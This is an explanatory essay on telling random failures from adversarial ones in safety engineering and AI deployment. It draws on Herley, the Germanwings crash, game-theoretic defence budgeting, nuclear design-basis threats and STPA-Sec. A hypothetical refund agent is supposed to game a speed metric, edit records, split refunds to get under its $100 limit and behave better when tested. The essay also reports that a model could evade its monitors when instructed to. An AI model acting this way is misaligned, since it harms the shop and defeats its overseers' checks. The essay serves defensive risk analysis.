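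Restrictions on cybersecurity are harder to judge because defenders and attackers want much the same help. Both need to find a browser's weaknesses, for example, whether to repair it or break into it. OpenAI initially planned to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, then add more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It expected its safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch, and warned that they could interrupt legitimate work, including defensive security and long tasks unrelated to security.

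During testing, Astra found two previously unknown weaknesses in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and OpenAI began reporting them to the developers. With wider access to Astra, defenders could presumably find and repair more weaknesses, but attackers could find more too. The harm from the delay therefore depends on whether defenders can repair weaknesses faster than attackers can use them, and on how soon attackers get a similar model elsewhere. OpenAI gives no estimate of either.

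### Why precautions accumulate

Cormac Herley's *Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (2016) gives another reason people take too many precautions. A break-in can show that a system is insecure, but no experience can show that it is secure, because an attack may still come later. So nobody can refute the claim that a particular precaution is necessary.

Suppose a company stops making its staff change their passwords every month, and a year passes without a break-in. A security officer can still say that the company was lucky, or that nobody has noticed the attackers yet. If there is a break-in, the officer can say that the company should have kept the rule. Engineers who drop a monthly valve inspection can judge the change more easily, because they can count how often valves fail before and after it.

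Herley concludes that precautions accumulate because a new attack, real or imagined, can justify adding one, but no observation can justify removing one. Organisations also have no systematic way to decide which precautions matter most, so they end up comparing assumptions.

OpenAI's monitoring of Astra may run into this problem. The company hopes to align future models so well that they never trigger the monitor. If it succeeds, running the monitor might waste computing power. But OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when instructed to, so a model that never triggered the monitor might have learned to evade it. A lack of alarms would therefore be unlikely to persuade anyone to switch the monitor off.

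Herley's argument is strongest for attacks that nobody has tested. Against known attacks, developers can remove a safeguard and measure the difference. Sharma and colleagues did this with a sample of prompts from their testers. When the model's refusal training was the only safeguard, 14% of the attacks succeeded. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. A company could use such results to decide whether the output classifier is worth its cost, though future attackers may write different prompts.

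### Which way should a door fail?

Designers also have to decide what a safeguard does when it breaks. When an electric lock loses power, it unlocks if it is fail-safe and stays locked if it is fail-secure. A fail-safe lock lets people escape a fire, but it also lets a burglar get in by cutting the power.

A fairly good compromise for an ordinary building is a door that stays locked from the outside but always opens from the inside with a mechanical handle. This works because the people who need to escape are inside and the burglar is outside.

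A company faces the same choice if its chatbot's filter crashes. It can let requests through unfiltered or stop answering until someone repairs the filter. Stopping prevents misuse, but it lets anyone who can crash the filter shut down the service. When OpenAI's monitor interrupts Astra, people using ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may be asked to review the action and continue, while a task running through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

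The controllers at Petro Rabigh were fail-safe in a different sense, since they shut the plant down when something went wrong. FireEye, the security firm that investigated, reported that some controllers entered a failed safe state while the attacker was reprogramming them, and that the resulting shutdown led the owner to investigate (quoted in CircleID, 2017). A feature that protects against random faults therefore exposed an attack. It helped that a refinery can stop safely, which an aircraft in flight can't do.

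### Germanwings flight 9525

After hijackers flew airliners into buildings on 11 September 2001, regulators required cockpit doors that people couldn't force open from the cabin. Designers also had to allow for pilots becoming ill, so on the Airbus A320 the crew could enter an emergency code on a keypad outside, and the door would unlock after a short delay if nobody in the cockpit responded. A pilot inside could block the keypad for five minutes at a time, in case a hijacker had forced someone to reveal the code.

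On 24 March 2015, the captain of Germanwings flight 9525, from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked him out and set the aircraft to descend. The captain knocked, called out and tried to break the door down, but about ten minutes later the aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. In its final report (2016), the French air accident investigator, the BEA, found that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately, and that the door's protection against intruders had made it impossible to enter the cockpit in time.

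The door worked as its designers intended. They had planned for a sick pilot inside the cockpit, which is a random hazard, and a hijacker outside, which is an adversarial one. They had also planned for a power cut, which would release the lock. But the compromise that works for an ordinary building depends on knowing which side the dangerous person is on, and on this flight the attacker was inside the cockpit, where the door protected him.

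The door's designers assumed a lot of adversarial pressure from the cabin and too little from the cockpit, so the crash was not simply a case of too much security. They could have given the captain a code that nobody inside the cockpit could block, but a hijacker might then have forced him to use it. We also can't say that the stronger doors did more harm than good, because nobody knows how many hijackings they prevented.

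There had been a warning in November 2013, when the captain of a Mozambican airliner locked out his co-pilot and crashed the plane in Namibia, killing all 33 people on board.

Within days of the Germanwings crash, Europe's aviation safety agency recommended that at least two people stay in the cockpit at all times. It relaxed the recommendation in 2016, and German airlines dropped the rule in 2017. Pilots had objected that having a flight attendant take a pilot's place in the cockpit meant keeping the door open longer, which might help a hijacker. Precautions can therefore be removed, at least when they make another recognised danger worse. It may be harder to remove one that only wastes time or money.

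### Who sees the cost?

A developer choosing safeguards for an AI system can compare only the costs it knows about. Some costs appear on every bill, but the developer may never learn about others.

| Cost | Who mainly bears it | When the developer sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for filters and monitors | Developer | On every bill |
| Paused training and delayed releases | Developer | Immediately |
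| Refusals of legitimate requests | Users | When users complain or the developer counts refusals |
| Delayed access to defensive tools | Other organisations and their customers | Rarely |
| A successful attack on someone else | The victims | Perhaps months later, if at all |

In ordinary times, this favours assuming too little adversarial pressure. A cheaper filter saves money today, while an attack may never happen, and if it does, someone else may suffer most of the harm. The developer may not know about the attack. According to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar, the earliest of Anthropic's incidents took place in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its records only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure.

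A missing safeguard can be just as hard to notice, because some users complain when a filter refuses too much, but they have no reason to complain when it is switched off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons didn't run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic hadn't noticed the gap earlier.

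The same bias can affect staff who review alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so models kept training in them for too long. Fixing an environment delays the work immediately, while the harm from leaving it alone may appear only in a later model and may never be traced back to the environment.

Competition strengthens the bias because a developer that pauses alone bears the losses from the delay, while the public gets much of the safety benefit and rivals may gain customers. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but rolled back that promise in February 2026. In August, Anthropic called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate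 its pace. Such coordination could reduce what each company loses by being cautious, but it would not help defenders who are waiting for access.

After a public disaster, the bias can reverse. An official who relaxes a rule will get the blame if another attack follows, but little credit for the inconvenience avoided. After 2001, aviation regulators could easily imagine another hijacking, whereas a pilot being locked out of the cockpit by a colleague must have seemed remote. Developers may be in a similar position after the incidents of 2026. Another break-in would make headlines, but a hospital's two-month wait for a better security tool probably wouldn't.

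The two biases can also exist in the same company. A product team judged by how many people use the chatbot will notice refusals, while a security team judged by whether anyone breaks in has little reason to care about them. The safeguards may then depend on which team has more influence, or which kind of failure happened last.

Developers can measure some of these hidden downsides. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic for a month in "shadow" mode, where it refused nothing, and counted the conversations it would have refused. A company could do the same and report the results separately for chemists, security researchers and other groups likely to set off false alarms.

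It can also check that its safeguards are running. If Anthropic had tested the contractors' channel each day with one request that the filter should block, it could have discovered the gap, which lasted eleven months, on its first day.

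## How can a method be chosen when the kind of hazard is uncertain?

In a hypothetical example, an online shop lets an AI agent answer customers' questions and approve refunds of up to $100, while staff must approve larger ones. Auditors discover that last week the agent approved 250 refunds it should have refused. Some of these may be ordinary mistakes, and others may have gone to customers who have learned what to say. The agent may also be knowingly approving refunds against the rules, because the shop scores it on how quickly it closes conversations. The shop can budget for about 250 bad refunds a week if the hazard is random, but an adversarial hazard could change enough by next month to make that estimate useless.

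### Checks on past failures

The easiest check is to run the same conversation repeatedly. If the agent approves a bad claim once in 20 runs, chance plays a large part. If it approves the claim all 20 times, it probably has a fixed defect, and engineers should look for the instruction or training example that causes it. However, a mistake that occurs 5% of the time won't appear at all in 36% of 20-run tests. The test also doesn't identify who benefits from the mistake, and a fraudster will use wording that works one time in 20 if he loses nothing by trying again.

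Changing a safeguard and checking whether the failures shift to other kinds of claim is more informative. Suppose that in 200 of the 250 bad refunds, the customer said an item had arrived broken, and in the other 50, that a parcel had never arrived. The shop now asks for a photo of anything broken. A week later, the agent approves only 40 bad claims for broken items, but 190 for missing parcels. If the failures were random, the number for missing parcels would have stayed between about 36 and 64, because the photo rule doesn't affect those claims.

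This check comes closest to the definition of an adversarial hazard, but a change in the claims could have other explanations. The courier may have lost more parcels that week, which the shop can allow for by applying the photo rule to a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves. Some customers whose parcels really were smashed may also say they never arrived, to avoid taking a photo. If the claims don't change, that proves little, because fraudsters whose method still works have no reason to change it, and those who switch to another shop disappear from the figures.

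Failures that cluster just below a threshold are another warning sign. Suppose there are four times as many bad refunds between $95 and $100 as between $90 and $95. Somebody may be aiming below the $100 limit, or the cluster may arise because many goods are priced at $99, so the auditors need to compare the refunds with the prices of the goods sold. They should also check who chose the amount. Customers who ask for $99 may have learned the limit. If they ask for $130 and the agent offers $99, the agent may be avoiding the wait for a member of staff. Fraudsters who expect auditors to look for a cluster can avoid creating one by varying their claims.

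The shop can also compare the agent's error rates in tests and in use. Suppose the agent approved 0.5% of unjustified claims in tests but approves 3% in use. Engineers could replay a random sample of real conversations in the test system. If the agent still approves 3%, real customers are sending harder claims than the testers did, either by accident or because some are searching for weak points. If the rate falls to 0.5%, the agent may behave better when it recognises a test, or the replay may have left out something important, such as live account data. Even equal rates in tests and in use are reassuring only if the auditors can recognise a bad refund, because a fraud that fools both the agent and the auditors is recorded as an honest claim.

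Finally, engineers can check whether safeguards fail together. Suppose the agent and a separate fraud filter each miss 10% of bad claims. If the misses are independent, about ten in 1,000 bad claims should get past both. If 60 do, the two safeguards may just happen to miss the same kinds of claims. A rise from ten to 60 would be more suspicious if both safeguards still performed as well as before on a fixed set of test claims. People may then be finding claims that pass both, although a new product line could have the same effect.

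To count these joint failures, the shop has to run both safeguards on every claim, even after one safeguard has refused it. If auditors look only at refunds that the shop paid, every bad refund they find will have passed both safeguards, so the safeguards will seem to fail together every time.

### A model with both kinds of attacker

The shop may still be unsure after all these checks, and it has to plan anyway. Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, studied the same problem in counter-terrorism. A government divides a budget among several targets. With probability *q*, the attacker is strategic, which means that he sees the defences and attacks wherever the expected loss is greatest. With probability 1 − *q*, he is non-strategic and chooses among the targets with fixed probabilities, whatever the government does.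 The government wants to minimise

expected loss = q × Σ hᵢpᵢxᵢ + (1 − q) × Σ gᵢpᵢxᵢ

Σ sums over all targets, *xᵢ* is the value of target *i*, and *pᵢ* is the chance that an attack on it succeeds, which falls as the government spends more there. The probability that the attacker chooses target *i* is *hᵢ* if he is strategic and *gᵢ* if he isn't. Each half of the formula uses the usual product of attack probability, chance of success and consequence, but only *hᵢ* changes with the defences.

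Shan and Zhuang used data on 47 US urban areas. They valued each area by an estimate of its expected property losses from terrorism, which ranged from $413 million for New York to $0.2 million for Fresno. The budget was $675 million, the total these areas received in federal security grants in 2004.

In one case, each extra $1 million spent on a city reduces an attack's chance of success there by about 1%. A non-strategic attacker targets only New York and Chicago, with equal probability. A government that prepares only for this attacker will spend about $400 million on New York and the rest of its budget on Chicago. A strategic attacker would then attack San Francisco, which has no defences. A government that prepares for a strategic attacker will spread the money over six cities so that the expected loss is the same in each. The table shows the expected loss from one attack, in millions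 of dollars.

| Plan | Non-strategic attacker | Strategic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Defend New York and Chicago | 7.5 | 57 |
| Spread over six cities | 20.9 | 20.9 |

If the attacker is non-strategic, spreading the money costs an extra 13.4. If he is strategic, it saves 36.1. The spread plan is therefore better when *q*, the probability that he is strategic, is above about 27%. The government should choose it even if it thinks there is a 70% chance that the attacker is non-strategic.

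This was the least favourable result for the spread plan in the 12 main cases. In the others, the plan designed for a strategist did better until the chance of a non-strategic attacker passed a threshold, which ranged from 81% to 100%. When Shan and Zhuang varied the budget from zero to $2 billion, the threshold stayed above 58%, although they mention extreme cases where it falls below 50%. They conclude that game-based plans are generally better even when a non-strategic attacker is considerably more likely. A government that has no idea which kind it faces, and so sets *q* at 50%, would usually do better to plan for a strategist.

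If a non-strategic attacker is equally likely to hit any of the 47 areas, the two plans are identical. This is because each dollar is assumed to remove a fixed percentage of an area's remaining expected loss. The next dollar therefore helps most in the area with the largest remaining expected loss, which is also where a strategic attacker would strike. If each dollar removed a fixed amount instead, the plans could differ even if a random attacker were equally likely to hit any area.

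The model includes only losses from attacks, not the harm to delayed travellers or to legitimate visitors whom guards turn away. Both plans cost $675 million. Shan and Zhuang also leave out secrecy, deception and deterrence, and they assume that the government knows *q*. An AI developer would have to add at least the harm from refusing legitimate requests, which can change the answer considerably.

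### How likely does an adversary have to be?

In the earlier example with two sites, spending the whole budget on site A left an expected loss of 65 against a random hazard and 80 against a strategist, while spreading it over sites A and B left 66.7 against either. Spreading the budget therefore raised the expected loss by 1.7 if the hazard was random, but lowered it by 13.3 if the hazard was a strategist.

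If the opponent is strategic with probability *q*, the expected loss from spending everything on A is

65 × (1 − q) + 80 × q = 65 + 15q

This is more than 66.7 when *q* is above 11%. The defender should therefore spread the money even if she is fairly confident that the hazard is random. Spreading it adds only 1.7 to the expected loss if the hazard is random, while failing to spread it adds 13.3 if the hazard is adversarial. No compromise between the two plans does better in this example, so the best plan switches from one to the other as *q* passes 11%.

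Now suppose that protecting site B also means searching everyone who visits it, which burdens legitimate use by 5 units.

| Plan | Loss against chance | Loss against a strategist | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 65 | 80 | q is below 44% |
| Spread, including the burden of 5 | 71.7 | 71.7 | q is above 44% |

The threshold has risen from 11% to 44%, although the sites and the attacker are the same. If the burden were above 13.3, the defender would do better to put everything on A even if she were certain the opponent was strategic.

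In general, the threshold is

q = cost of unnecessary caution / (cost of unnecessary caution + cost of misplaced trust)

where each cost is the extra loss from choosing the wrong plan. With the burden, these are 6.7 and 8.3, and 6.7/15 is about 44%.

The calculation can also show whether it is worth finding out more about *q*. Without the burden, a defender who thinks *q* is between 20% and 80% should spread the money wherever *q* falls in that range, so narrowing the range wouldn't change her plan, although it might if the burden is included.

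Suppose she starts at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. She strengthens a safeguard and sees the failures move in a way she considers eight times as likely with a strategic opponent as without one. The odds become 8 to 9, which makes *q* about 47%, and she should now spread the money despite the burden. If she had started at 5%, the same evidence would have raised *q* only to about 30%. Both the starting figure and the factor of eight are judgements, so she should try several values before relying on the answer.

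Using a single *q* also treats all strategic opponents as alike. In *A game-theoretic approach to assess adversarial risks*, Meng, Wiens and Schultmann (2014) describe a railway operator who may face either of two kinds of terrorist. One wants to weaken the state but needs public support, so he would rather damage the building or its control systems when few passengers are there. The other wants as many deaths as possible, so he prefers to attack a crowded platform. In their scoring, three units of defence around the building and control systems would deter the first terrorist but wouldn't affect the second's preferred plan.

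The online shop has a similar problem. A cap on refunds will discourage people who want money, but not someone who wants an embarrassing screenshot. Meng and colleagues also observe that past targets often remain attractive, so classic risk analysis and game theory frequently give the same forecast. The shop's records may therefore be useful even if some customers are strategic, as long as those customers still want the same things.

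### Accidents and sabotage at nuclear plants

Nuclear plants in the United States use separate methods for accidents and sabotage, so they don't have to estimate *q*. Qi and colleagues recommend a similar approach for AI.

To assess accidents at nuclear plants, analysts use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, distinguishes several levels of analysis in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*. At Level 1, analysts estimate how often accidents will damage the reactor core. At Level 2, they estimate how often such accidents will release radioactivity.

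For sabotage, the NRC sets a design-basis threat, which describes the attackers that a plant must be able to stop. *Purpose and scope*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), describes them as well trained and willing to kill or be killed. They may come in several groups through different entrances, with automatic weapons, explosives and help from an employee. The threat also includes vehicle bombs on land or water and cyber attacks, all listed without probabilities.

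The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* describes the design-basis threat as the most severe attack that a plant's guards must be able to repel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires plants to defend against this threat with "high assurance", but each plant can develop its own strategy. The NRC reviews the threat regularly and revises it when necessary. A plant can test its guards with a mock attack, without waiting for a real one or guessing when one might come.

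An AI company could do the same. The shop might decide that its agent must withstand ten people with 500 accounts, a month to work and a copy of the refund policy. It would then give testers those resources, and the agent would pass if they got less than $5,000. The shop has to decide that a gang of this size is worth preparing for, but it doesn't need to know how likely one is.

That decision is also the main weakness of the method, because a plant may have no defense against an attack just outside the description. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the NRC expanded the threat description to include attacks from land, water and the internet, but not from the air. The current text of the description still doesn't mention aircraft.

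The two methods' results are also difficult to compare. An older NRC document describes a study of how often reactor cores might melt. The researchers left out the results of design-basis threat assessments because these contained no information on frequency. So a manager who can use PRA to compare two pumps can't use these assessments to calculate whether to spend the next million dollars on pumps or guards.

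Analysts can't keep the two analyses entirely separate, because saboteurs can cause failures together that PRA treats as independent, as the attackers at Petro Rabigh could have done. Security measures can also make accidents worse. For example, a gate that slows intruders may slow an engineer who needs to reach a valve. A separate rule requires plants to manage such conflicts between safety and security, and NRC's *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* refers to guidance on how to do so.

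The National Research Council's *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011) advised against using PRA to design security for US nuclear weapons sites. Its committee saw no comprehensive way to list attackers' possible strategies or to give each a probability of success. But it recommended keeping some PRA tools. For instance, a fault tree without numbers can still show that two alarms depend on the same power cable. This would help with one of the main shortcomings the committee found, which was how the sites handled interactions and dependencies between their security measures.

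### Adding attackers to a safety case

Organisations that already have a safety case may not need a separate analysis for attacks. *Security-Informed Safety* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud, 2013) shows how to revise an existing case, using an outline for a device such as an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a patient's bloodstream. The main claim is that the pump works properly in use. Smaller claims support this, for example that staff know how to operate the pump and that it will cope with future events.

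Including attackers does not change the hazards, since an overdose is dangerous whatever caused it, but it may change the judgements about likelihood and much of the supporting argument. It may be enough for accidents to show that the pump will keep working after a component fails, but the hospital also has to consider that attackers and their tools will improve. A safeguard that is adequate today may therefore become weaker even if it stays the same, and the hospital may have to replace the pump sooner than planned.

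The claim that the hospital received the same pump engineers evaluated also needs more support, because somebody could have tampered with the pump on the way. Even the evidence may be unreliable, since a malicious testing tool could insert code into the pump or leave out faults it found. Bloomfield and colleagues add that security considerations are likely to cast doubt on whether safety barriers are independent.

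The proposed risk assessment has eight steps. Assessors describe the system, identify possible threats and adjust their models of the system to account for those threats. They then make a preliminary analysis, work out specific attacks, match these to the people who might carry them out, review the remaining defences and report the results. During the later steps, they concentrate on attacks with large consequences and on differences from the existing analysis, so they don't have to repeat all the work on accidents.

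British government guidance takes the same position. *Security-informed safety*, from the National Protective Security Authority, says a safety case is incomplete and unconvincing if it ignores security. But the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a professional network, found little guidance on how to structure a joint safety and security argument when it published its own *Security Informed Safety* (2025). An AI developer who wants to write a joint argument will still have to make many of these choices alone.

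### Starting from the loss

A security-informed safety case still requires assessors to identify the threats. STPA-Sec, the method in Young and Leveson's *Systems thinking for safety and security* (2013), starts instead with the losses an organisation wants to prevent and the system states that make them possible. It extends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to deliberate attacks.

*RL-STPA* (2026) describes five steps in STPA. Analysts define the losses and hazards, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, identify unsafe control actions, work out how these could happen, and write requirements to prevent them.

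In the shop, approving a refund is a control action that can be unsafe in several ways. The agent might approve a refund for an item the customer kept, or refuse one for an item that arrived broken. It might pay before the returned item reaches the warehouse, or keep refunding a monthly subscription for longer than it should.

Analysts then ask how each unsafe action could happen. Suppose the agent refunds a customer who kept the item, because the shop's records wrongly show a return. A scanner may have read the wrong label, the customer may have sent back an empty box, or the agent may have changed the record itself to finish the task. STPA-Sec adds the deliberate causes at this stage, but the earlier steps are the same as for accidents. One requirement would prevent the wrong refund in all three cases: the shop should pay only after warehouse staff have confirmed what is in the box, in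 a record that the agent can't edit.

This makes STPA-Sec useful when the kind of hazard is uncertain, since analysts can often find a good safeguard without determining who or what caused the failure. It can also help them find losses they would miss if they only counted broken parts. When the customer returns an empty box, for example, the scanner, the agent and the payment system may all work as intended. Leveson (2020) therefore argues that neither safety nor security is the same as reliability.

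Researchers have begun to apply STPA to advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) analyzes a hypothetical agent that an intelligence agency uses to monitor chats for bomb threats. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the requirement that safeguards always match or exceed a model's actual capabilities and autonomy. This requirement is sensible but hard to check, because developers may not know what a new model can do.

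STPA also assumes the worst conditions and doesn't estimate likelihood. Opening every returned box would prevent the loss, but STPA can't show whether this is worth the wages. The shop would still need an estimate of how many boxes are empty, and a plan in case the checks begin to change that number.

### A hazard register

The shop can combine these methods in a hazard register, a list of hazards and how the shop assesses each one. Unlike NIST's combined ratings, the register separates counts of past failures from judgements about opponents. Each row also includes a trigger, an observation that would make the shop reconsider how it classified the hazard.

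| Source of hazard | Method | Evidence | Trigger for reclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, such as an unlucky choice of words | Failure rate and fault tree | Repeated runs and a weekly audit of randomly chosen refunds | Failures cluster just below $100, or move when a safeguard changes |
| Fixed defect, such as misreading the rule on sale items | Find and repair the cause; until then, use a failure rate for the current mix of claims | The same mistake in repeated runs | Claims about sale items rise much faster than sales |
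| Selection, if the shop retrains the agent on customer ratings | Compare versions, using an audit that is not part of the training score | Bad refunds in each version | Ratings and bad refunds rise together |
| Many unconnected cheats | Daily rate, measured again after each change | Daily counts with a variance close to their average | A sudden cluster, or the same wording from many accounts |
| Organised fraudsters | Design-basis threat and red teaming | How much money testers get with fixed resources | The same claims continue unchanged after several changes to the safeguards |
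| The agent, if it works around its limits | Insider threat model, with limits that the agent can't change | Tests with impossible tasks, and records of unusual payments | It finds a new route after a repair, or tries to hide one |

A trigger can also give the shop a reason to drop a precaution, which Herley argues is usually missing. For example, if the supposed fraudsters turn out to be sending one fixed message, a failure rate may be good enough for measuring the risk they pose. Each row should also have a review date, since a hazard that nobody is watching can change without setting off any trigger.

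The trigger for the agent is different, because the shop already treats it as a possible insider. If the agent finds a new route, the shop should stop using the agent's past failure rate, even for small refunds, and stop letting it approve them until testers have looked for other routes.

Suppose auditors notice that the agent has started splitting refunds for $180 items into two refunds of $90. They can't tell whether customers asked for this or the agent thought of it. The shop can immediately change the payment system so that the $100 limit applies to the whole order, which prevents split refunds in either case. The auditors can then read the conversations to find out whose idea it was. They should also check how much store credit the agent is giving away, because the new limit doesn't cover it.
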